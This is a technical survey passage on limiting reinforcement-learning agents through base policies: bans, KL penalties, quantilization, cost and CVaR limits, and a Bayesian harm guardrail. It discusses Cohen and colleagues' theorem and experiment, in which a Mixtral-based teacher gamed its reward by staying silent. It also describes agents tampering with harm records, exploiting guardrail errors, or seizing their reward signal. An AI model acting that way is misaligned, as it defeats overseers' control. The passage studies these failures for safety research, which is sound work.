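A designer can't forbid crossing by giving Self-AIXI a strong prior that it never crosses. The agent still takes whichever action looks best, so if that is crossing, it crosses and learns that its prior about itself was wrong. Even if the convergence proof were complete, it would guarantee only that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI, and AIXI can have a dogmatic prior.

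### Conditions and warning signs

| Guarantee | Condition | Sign that the condition has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The belief concentrates on the true model | the true model has positive weight, and informative observations keep arriving | something happens that every model ruled out, or the belief stops changing while it is still uncertain |
| The agent correctly predicts the results of its own policy | the true environment has positive weight | predictions about routine actions keep failing |
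| A Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally | it can recover from every mistake, and it looks further ahead over time | it permanently stops trying an action that it is still unsure about |
| Posterior sampling has low regret on average | environments occur as often as the prior predicts | across many tasks, supposedly rare environments turn up often |
| A slightly wrong prior costs little reward | the priors differ by less than 1/(2nH), and small changes in belief cause small changes in behaviour | two experts' priors differ by more than this, or a tiny change in belief reverses the agent's choice |
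| A near-Bayes-optimal agent performs well in the true environment | the prior is close to the truth | often none in the agent's own records; other people do better with actions it avoids |
| A PAC-MDP agent makes few costly mistakes | it may try every action, and no mistake is irreversible | the designer has to forbid an action, or one mistake could end the task |
| Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI | its classes include the true environment and its own policy, and it is sensible off-policy | after an unusual action in simulation, it behaves differently from what it predicted |

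## Turning a policy prior into a limit on behaviour

If a villager says that no payoff would justify crossing the bridge, safe crossings shouldn't weaken that advice, because it isn't a prediction of how often the bridge fails. To keep the advice in force, the designer can choose a base policy π₀ and limit how far the agent may depart from it. Suppose π₀ describes how careful villagers travel, and the designer knows it exactly and trusts it. (The next section covers base policies that the agent has to learn.) The strength of the protection depends on how the designer measures the departure.

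### Removing actions altogether

The strictest limit multiplies each action's base probability by 0 if the action is forbidden and by 1 otherwise, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, suggest this for a dialogue system that must never swear. Their printed formula swaps the 0 and the 1, so implementing it as written would allow only responses that contain swearing. Filtering, in which the agent draws actions from the base policy until one is allowed, has the same effect as the strict limit.

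*Bayesian Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Prior Knowledge Rules* (Titsias and Nikoloutsopoulos, 2018) combines such rules with learning. The agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ) · f, where Q is the action's estimated value, β sets how much Q matters, and f expresses prior knowledge. A high enough Q can outweigh a small f, but if f is zero the agent never chooses the action.

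In Titsias and Nikoloutsopoulos's mazes, f is zero for any action that once left the agent where it was, such as walking into a wall, and for any move that undoes the previous one. These rules suit a maze where actions always have the same effect, but they admit that the rules may hold only approximately elsewhere. If the right move fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent in place, the agent has a 65% chance of banning that move within ten attempts. It will then never try the move again, so it can't find out that the ban was a mistake.

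When the agent learns off-policy, acting on one policy while learning another, the rules restrict only the policy that collects experience. The designer also has to apply them to the policy the agent finally uses.

If the villager's rule is wrong and the bridge is sound and harmless, a ban makes the agent lose 0.6 in reward per trip, or about 60 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. The loss could be far larger in a flood if the bridge is the only way out. A ban also covers only the actions someone thought to list, so an agent that may not cross the bridge can still knock stones onto the boats from the bank.

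Removing some actions makes the others more likely. If the forbidden actions had 90% of the probability under the base policy, each remaining action becomes ten times as likely, including any rare and dangerous ones that the designer forgot to forbid.

### Penalizing departures with KL divergence

A softer limit charges the agent for departing from the base policy. KL divergence measures the departure:

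KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are the same. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the agent ever takes an action that the base policy never takes, the divergence is infinite, so this penalty rules out those actions.

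Let V(a) be the expected return of action a. The agent chooses π to maximize

Σₐ π(a) V(a) − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where λ is the price of each nat. To find the solution, define a candidate policy

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(V(a)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives V(a) = λ log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

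The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states. The formula is exact for sequences only if the agent controls everything in them, as a language model does when it writes a text. If chance also affects the sequence, the formula would make lucky outcomes more likely too, which no policy can do.

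Suppose the base policy takes an action with probability 0.001, and the action is worth 10 more than the alternative. At λ = 1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the agent takes it 96% of the time. At λ = 5, the factor is e², or about 7.4, and the agent takes it 0.7% of the time.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(V/λ) as the likelihood. They apply this to language models, where the base policy is the model before fine-tuning and the reward comes from human preferences. If the reward for a text is the log probability that it is inoffensive, then at λ = 1 the solution is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text.

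The likelihood has to be a probability, so this reading requires rewards of zero or less. Titsias and Nikoloutsopoulos call it "rather artificial" for that reason. But if rewards have a maximum, the designer can subtract that maximum from every reward without changing the policy.

Under the Bayesian reading, a large enough return can overcome any non-zero prior, which is a safety concern. The same is true of Wingate and colleagues' policy search, which used the same formula. On a single trip over a sound bridge, crossing is worth 0.6 more than walking round, so setting λ to 0.87 at most doubles the odds of crossing. If the payoff for a successful crossing then rises from 2 to 6, with nothing changed about the boats, the odds become about 81 times the base odds, and a base probability of 0.1% becomes 7.5%.

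### How likely a rare event can become

A designer might prefer to fix the total divergence instead of its price. Suppose that an event has probability p under the base policy and p′ under the agent's policy. Sorting all outcomes into "the event happens" and "it doesn't" can't increase the KL divergence, so with a total budget of B nats

p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ B

An agent reaches this limit by using its whole budget to make the event more likely, without changing the relative probabilities of everything else. The table gives the highest possible p′ when p is one in a million.

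| Total budget in nats | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2.3 | 20% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Even a budget of 1 nat lets the event become about 95,000 times as likely. The budget in the top row limits the increase to a factor of ten, but it hardly lets the agent change its behaviour, since no action's probability could move by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

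The budget also has to cover the whole task, because an agent allowed to diverge from the prior by 1 nat per step can accumulate 14 nats in 14 steps. That is enough for it to produce with certainty some sequences that have a one-in-a-million probability under the prior.

Designers often stop training when the divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that adding an explicit divergence penalty often makes little difference compared with this early stopping. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty increased the measured reward but not the true reward.

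A KL penalty works especially badly if the reward has occasional huge errors. Raising an event from a tiny probability p to a modest probability d adds roughly d · log(1/p) nats of KL divergence. If the reward for the event is too high by R, the agent gains about d · R in false reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that R grows faster than log(1/p) as events get rarer, then for any λ there is some event whose false reward outweighs the penalty. For example, if a one-in-a-million event has an error of 1,000, an agent limited to 1 nat of divergence can gain about 95 units of false reward.

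*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies this problem and includes a simulation in which the measured reward was the sum of true utility and an independent error. The program drew up to 65,536 samples and kept the one with the highest measured reward. When the errors followed a normal distribution, the true utility of the chosen sample kept rising with the number of samples. When they followed the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, samples were chosen for their large errors, and true utility never rose significantly above zero, the average for a random sample.

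### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed a method she called quantilization, which limits the factor by which any event can become more likely. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, includes her example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market. A maximizer might crash the market if its utility function didn't account for crashes.

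A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by value.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, splitting the last one if necessary.
3. Choose among these actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantilizer divides the base probability of each action it keeps by q and sets the others to zero. So no action, and no event that depends on the choice of action, becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. At q = 0.1, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy can be as high as log 10, or 2.3 nats. If the only constraint were a KL limit of that size, the same event could have a probability of up to 20%.

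The same factor limits expected harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does, on average, at most ten times as much damage to boats as the villagers' way of travelling, even if the designer has never heard of the boats. A policy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the villagers do would break this limit if only that action caused harm. Among the policies that stay within 1/q for every action, the quantilizer has the highest expected value, because it gives the best actions as much probability as they are allowed.

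*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example in which a generator has three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare output scores highest even though it is the worst. Applying each limit to these numbers gives the following results.

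| Policy | Probability of the worst output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2% | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 |

Both methods help when the designer sets them gently. The designer can tell from q in advance how likely the worst output can become, whereas with λ this also depends on the size of the errors in the reward.

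However, quantilization multiplies the risks of the base policy, so that policy must already be very safe. If the villagers cross the bridge on 3.8% of trips and crossing has the highest value, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 crosses on 38%. Rare disasters are a particular problem because records can't show how rare they are. A thousand trips without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of 0.3%, which the quantilizer could raise to 3%.

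*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that the operator can keep lowering q, which appears to improve performance but increases the risk, until the system fails, and that this failure may be sudden. One reply is to fix q beforehand. If the base policy's expected harm is h and the designer can tolerate expected harm of up to H, then q must be at least h/H. This takes the choice away from whoever is watching the performance figures, but it requires an estimate of h. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents with faulty reward signals, leaves open the question of when an agent could set its own threshold.

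*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Building an unrestricted successor is itself an action, so it can become at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. This limit gives good protection if the base policy never writes software, but weaker protection if writing software is the agent's job. The limit doesn't apply to the successor once it exists.

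Repeated use also weakens the limit. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, each step can make an action up to ten times as likely as it is under the base policy. These factors multiply, so after six steps a one-in-a-million sequence could become certain. The designer can avoid this by having the agent rank and sample whole plans. But the cap applies to good plans too, so if an excellent plan is one in a million under the base policy, the agent will hardly ever choose it.

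Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, but a simple approximation needs no training. The agent draws N plans from the base policy and carries out the best one, which makes any plan at most N times as likely as under the base policy. The *Catastrophic Goodhart* simulation uses this method, and the Lévy result shows that a cap on harm doesn't make the agent useful when the reward is bad enough.

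### Limiting expected cost

If the designer can define harm, the agent can predict it using its model of the environment. The limit then depends on the agent's belief, so evidence can loosen or tighten it.

*Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2017) gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximizes expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost below a limit c. It starts with known rewards and costs and a Dirichlet prior over the transition probabilities.

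The belief becomes part of the state, as in the Bayes-adaptive methods described earlier. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Lee and colleagues collect a finite sample of them. After each observation, the agent moves to a sampled belief close to its exact one. A linear program then finds how often the agent should take each action in each combination of state and belief. The solution usually involves some randomness. If every crossing costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and c is 10, an agent that would otherwise always cross could do so on 10% of its trips.

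They compared this with CBEETLE, a version of BEETLE with cost limits that Kim, Kim and Poupart present in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal near a cliff. Falling off gave a reward of −10, and being at or near the edge incurred a cost. Only the chance of slipping was unknown to the agent.

| Cost limit | CBEETLE, reward | CBEETLE, cost | Lee and colleagues, reward | Lee and colleagues, cost |
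|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 121 | 92 | 166 | 65 |
| 50 | 53 | 44 | 161 | 45 |
| 30 | −105 | 55 | 150 | 26 |

The new method kept to every limit, and its agent took a longer route as the limit fell. CBEETLE exceeded the strictest limit by more than 80% and took about three hours to compute a policy, compared with 90 seconds for the new method.

In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The cost was the cart's distance from the centre, and the agent lost reward if the pole fell or the cart went too far. Lowering the cost limit from 50 to 30 cut the average cost from 30 to 7 but raised the lost reward from 0.51 to 3.19, because the agent met the limit by letting the pole fall more often. A designer who cared about falls would have done better with the looser limit or with a cost for falling.

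Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward their approximation can lose. The bound has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator, so at a discount factor of 0.99 it is informative only if every possible belief is extremely close to a sampled one. It also covers only reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the true cost stays below c.

Even an exact solution would limit only the expected cost. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident with a cost of 1,000. The expected cost is 10, so a limit of 10 allows the action.

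### Planning for the worst outcomes

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) make this objection to limits on expected cost in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent maximizes its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose α = 0.2 and a single crossing has a 5% chance of failing. The worst 20% of outcomes then consists of 5% with a return of 0 and 15% with a return of 2, which average 1.5. Walking round returns only 1, so the agent crosses. If the chance of failure is 20% or more, the CVaR of crossing is 0 and the agent walks.

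The agent also behaves as though an adversary could make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. In the example, the adversary raises the chance of failure from 5% to 25%, which again gives crossing a value of 1.5. It can use its factor of 1/α to make bad models, bad luck within a model, or both more probable. So the agent guards against both its ignorance of the bridge and bad luck on a bridge it knows. But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so a hazard with a prior probability of zero stays at zero.

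Rigter and colleagues find a policy by treating planning as a game between the agent and the adversary and searching the tree of possible moves. One of their tests was a driving task with four types of road and uncertain travel times.

| What the planner maximizes | Average return, worst 3% | Average return, worst 20% | Average return overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
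| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

The most cautious planner gave up about 40% of the average return to make the worst 3% of journeys roughly four times as good. In another test, the agent could bet on a game it would probably win. With α = 0.2, it averaged 46.8 from a starting sum of 10, but lost everything in the worst 3% of runs. With α = 0.03, it hardly bet at all and finished with its original 10. The designer therefore has to choose α to match how rare the harm is.

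In both tests, the true environment came from the agent's own prior, so neither shows how well the method works when that prior is wrong. The method also scales poorly, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with task length and CVaR is hard to optimize. The planner has to recompute its belief at each point in the search, which rules out complex priors.

A designer who doesn't trust the prior's probabilities could plan for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns that this may lower performance in almost every model to protect against one very unlikely model. These methods usually use the average return within each model, so they also leave out the risk of bad luck on a particular run.

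### Blocking actions that might cause harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail weights theories of the world by how probable they are, and each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Averaging these harm probabilities could hide the danger if the correct theory has little weight, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

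The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any plausible theory exceeds a threshold C.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the plausible set. The guardrail's estimate is then never below the true probability of harm. The proof doesn't require independent observations, which matters because an agent's own choices affect what it observes. Their other result, for independent data, applies only after an unknown number of observations.

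Suppose the harm is falling in the river, the belief about the bridge starts at 50:50, and C is 30%. The theory that the bridge is bad gives an 80% chance of falling, so the guardrail blocks crossing at first. The table shows how many more strangers must cross safely than fail before each kind of guardrail lets the agent cross.

| Guardrail | Net safe crossings needed |
|---|---|
| Average over theories | 2 |
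| Plausible set, 95% guarantee | 3 |
| Plausible set, 99.9% guarantee | 6 |

This caution about the bridge is sensible, but it wouldn't preserve the villager's advice. If hitting a boat also counts as harm, records of safe crossings give no evidence about that harm, and the guardrail can keep blocking. But someone has to include hitting boats in the definition of harm, or at least provide data from which the system can learn that boats matter. Bengio and colleagues leave constructing such data to future work.

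One experiment tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, so the highest-reward actions were also the most dangerous. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and both deaths and rewards were low. With α close to 1, the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over theories, and were sometimes worse on both deaths and reward.

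The guarantee doesn't cover those intermediate values. There were 1,024 theories with equal prior probability, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. For large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The threshold C applies to each action separately. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at C = 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together have a 93% chance of killing the agent.

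An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "somebody has recorded harm" make identical predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't distinguish them. A small enough α is likely to keep both in the plausible set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to compute the beliefs at all in a realistic system, and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates. Rewarding the agent for getting actions approved would encourage it to find those errors.

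### Choosing a limit

| Requirement | Suitable limit | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a particular action | remove the action and supply a safe alternative | the designer can recognize the action in every form, and the rule is right |
| Improve on the base policy without changing its general character | KL penalty | reward errors are small, and no rare event is catastrophic |
| Keep harms rare even if nobody has listed them | quantilize whole plans | the base policy's expected harm is still acceptable after multiplying by 1/q |
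| Keep a routine cost, such as wear or delay, within a budget | limit on expected cost | the cost measures the right thing, and the belief is roughly correct |
| Avoid very bad runs | CVaR planning | the return includes the harm, and the prior gives bad models realistic weight |
| Block an action whose danger is uncertain | guardrail with a plausible set of theories | the prior includes the true theory, and α is small enough |
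| Switch to a cautious policy before costs build up | Wendl and colleagues' method | the cautious policy is safe in every plausible environment |

A designer can combine these limits, but the order matters. Suppose the villagers cross the bridge on 3.8% of trips, crossing has the highest value, and the designer wants to ban crossing and quantilize with q = 0.1. If the ban comes first, quantilizing makes any other action at most 10.4 times as likely as it was among the villagers. If the agent quantilizes first, crossing makes up 38% of the resulting distribution, and removing it raises that limit to 16 times.

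## Using a base policy learned from trusted behaviour

Nobody can write down exactly how careful villagers travel, so a designer who wants their behaviour as a base policy has to record some of it and train a predictor on the records. The base policy is an estimate of the villagers' policy, and the limit keeps the agent near that estimate. Language models are the main example. Developers train a model to predict human text, then train it further for reward, often with a KL penalty for departing from the original predictor.

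In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of limit may not restrain a capable agent. Their base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator well. Even a very good imitator must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because its data can't rule them out. A reward-seeking agent can then choose those actions.

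### Near the imitator but far from the person

Training an imitator reduces KL(person‖imitator), which averages over what the person does, so actions the person never takes have little effect on it. The constraint on the agent limits KL(agent‖imitator), which averages over what the agent does. Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show that both divergences can be small while the agent behaves nothing like the person.

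Suppose the person's coin never lands heads, the imitator's coin lands heads 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(person‖imitator) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero. But KL(agent‖person) is infinite, because the agent sometimes gets heads and the person never does. A more accurate imitator doesn't help unless its chance of heads is exactly zero.

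Suppose the guide never crosses the bridge and the imitator starts with a uniform prior over the guide's probability of crossing. After 98 trips without a crossing, the imitator predicts a crossing with probability 1/100, and after 9,998 trips, with probability 1/10,000. This probability never reaches zero, so an agent with any KL budget may sometimes cross.

### What the imitator has to allow for when something new happens

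In that example, more data at least increases the agent's penalty for crossing. A richer imitator can lose this protection in new situations. Suppose it has watched the guide walk round on a thousand dry days and considers two policies. One always walks round, and the other walks round until it first snows and then crosses every time. The second takes ten more bits to describe, and the prior halves a policy's weight for each extra bit, so the second policy starts out 1,024 times less likely. Both policies predict every dry trip perfectly, so no number of dry trips changes that ratio.

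When it snows, the imitator gives crossing a probability of 1/1025, although the guide would never cross. An agent that crosses uses log 1025, about 6.9 nats, of its budget. The imitator's predictions depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions, so the crossing rules out the first policy. From then on, the imitator gives crossing in snow a probability of 1, and later crossings use none of the budget. Even with a total budget of 1 nat, the agent could make this switch with a probability of 22%.

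Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every prediction rule that a computer program can express and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable one, there is a policy π that is worth more than v and satisfies

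KL(π‖ξ) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) ] / log 2

Here ξ is the imitator, U is the utility function the agent maximizes, h is the history so far, and ξ(h) is the probability ξ assigned to h. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, under the observations that make it largest.

The proof builds the policies that the imitator can't rule out:

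1. Take any program in the imitator's class and make a modified copy. Until E happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the original. Afterwards, it searches for a policy worth more than v and predicts that policy's actions.
2. The copy needs Δ extra bits, which is the sum in the square brackets above. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Original and copy give the same probability to everything before E, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged.
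4. Do this for every program. When E happens, the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief.
5. All the copies predict the same reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of future actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is at most Δ · log 2, and so is its average, which is the KL divergence.

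The last step gives a bound of Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. The printed theorem divides by log 2, whereas the proof multiplies by it. This makes no difference with base-2 logarithms, because log 2 is then 1. With natural logarithms, the printed bound is still true but about twice as large as it needs to be. For example, if Δ is 20 bits, the printed bound is 28.9 nats and the proof gives 13.9. A designer who relied on the printed version might wrongly think that a budget of 20 nats was too small for the reward-seeking policy.

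Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent that could get maximal reward by taking control of its own reward signal. A utility function that adds up rewards has a very short program. If taking control is the only way to get near-maximal reward permanently, and the agent is clever enough to see this, it can behave like the imitator, which uses none of the budget, until something simple and new happens, and then switch. The people whose behaviour trained the imitator might never have done anything similar.

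### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in d or K(U). It does affect the last term, because ξ(h) shrinks as the history grows, but this effect is small. Even if the history has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), a program can encode that probability approximately in a few dozen bits by specifying only the exponent.

More data mainly raises K(E), because the simple events have already happened and only complicated ones are still new. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of time.

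The proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T", which is always new when it happens and is about as complex as the number T. Some huge numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple step number still to come. But the proposition doesn't limit how long the agent has to wait for it, and an agent that runs for a year won't reach step ten to the power of a billion. What matters in practice for such an agent is how often its surroundings produce something simple and new, like the first snow. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

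They also show that limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence works much worse. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected utility, even if the base policy is the trusted person's exact policy. An agent with a limit of 0.1 could have an almost 10% chance of following a plan that the person would never follow, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence would rule that plan out.

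### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether real systems behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had only learned to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the same Mixtral model wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

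They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer constrained it, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised that budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

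With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student did the same. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. A cheerful reply could earn more but uses many tokens, so a long series of empty exchanges earns a higher total. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave silence a high probability, so continuing used very little more. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make the student's silence certain, but it used nearly all of its budget trying and had moderate success.

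Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

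Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies became more common with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10. A small divergence per token therefore gives little assurance if the agent can change the whole conversation by diverging once, and they advise developers to track the total divergence.

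The paper argues that the agent is further from real teachers than from the model of them, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and surely fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. This frequency is a guess that wasn't checked against any training data. Blank worksheets and badly copied transcripts also contain speaker labels with nothing after them, and the model may have learned silence from those. The argument is weaker for the 10-nat agents. If such an agent fell silent in only half its conversations, silence alone would imply a divergence of at least 10 nats only if real teachers did this in no more than about one in two billion conversations.

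Cohen and colleagues think the experiment confirms that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people don't exhibit, and that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. It doesn't confirm the theorem's other main idea, that near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them, because silence is simple for a different reason. They also say that both the base model and the training were too weak to produce the failure that the theorem describes.

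### How far the theorem applies

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary as real predictors improve. A less sophisticated imitator isn't necessarily safer. One that kept separate counts for each state would have no data about a snowy bridge, so it might assign crossing a probability of 50%. The agent could then cross while diverging from the imitator by only 0.7 nats.

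A more serious weakness is the size of Δ. A hundred characters of ordinary code take 800 bits, or about 555 nats, and a program that recognizes an event and searches for a good policy would probably be longer. The Mixtral agents had budgets of at most 20 nats. So the theorem doesn't show that a tight lifetime budget fails, although it could still fail if the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy more probability than the bound guarantees. The theorem is more worrying for agents that run for a long time, because an allowance of 0.01 nats per step comes to 1,000 nats over 100,000 steps, and the agent can save it up.

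A penalty has a similar problem because the agent incurs it only once, when it switches, but keeps collecting the extra reward. With λ = 5 per nat, the penalty for switching to crossing in the snow deducts about 35 units of reward. If the bridge is sound, the agent gains an extra 0.6 per snowy trip and makes up for the penalty after about 58 of them, ignoring discounting.

The theorem shows that a low-divergence policy with near-maximal utility exists, but whether that policy is harmful depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues cite other work to argue that near-maximal reward is likely to be bad when the reward omits something people care about, as also happened with the villager's boats. If the reward included everything people care about, the theorem would mean that a policy could achieve nearly the best outcome while staying close to the base policy.

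In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until somebody wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps they would never have taken. Any limit based on imitation has this drawback, and Cohen and colleagues accept that theirs could restrict superhuman performance. A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail, and suggested checking whether a summary of the agent's behaviour also looks normal, since a conversation can look ordinary token by token and still be strange as a whole.

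### Asking for help when the candidate policies disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible policies, chosen by the same rule as the guardrail's plausible theories in the previous section, so a smaller α includes more policies. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it. These minimums often add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

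If α = 0.0001 on the first snowy day, the policy that crosses in snow is in the set, because its posterior probability is about 0.001. Crossing and walking round each have probability zero under one of the two policies, so both minimums are zero and the imitator is certain to ask. The guide walks round, which rules out the policy that crosses, and on later snowy days the imitator walks round without asking. With α = 0.01, the imitator would have ignored that policy and walked round on the first snowy day without asking.

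As with the guardrail, if α is far enough below the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy, that policy will very probably never leave the set. While it remains in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. This fixes the problem with the coin, because any agent within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the demonstrator, and an agent with a finite budget never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never choose.

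The imitator comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake, like a driver who gets a new car after each crash. Their results cover a single life with no restarts, and they let the environment and the demonstrator depend on the entire history. They prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, A is the number of actions and w is the prior probability of the true policy, then

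E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over all time, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate forever. But with two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for that many steps. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w.

The imitator did far better in a small simulation. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose the features of restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the demonstrator, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. If the models started out equally likely, the theoretical bound for this problem is about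 2 × 10⁵⁰. But the models included the true demonstrator, and there were only three clients to learn about.

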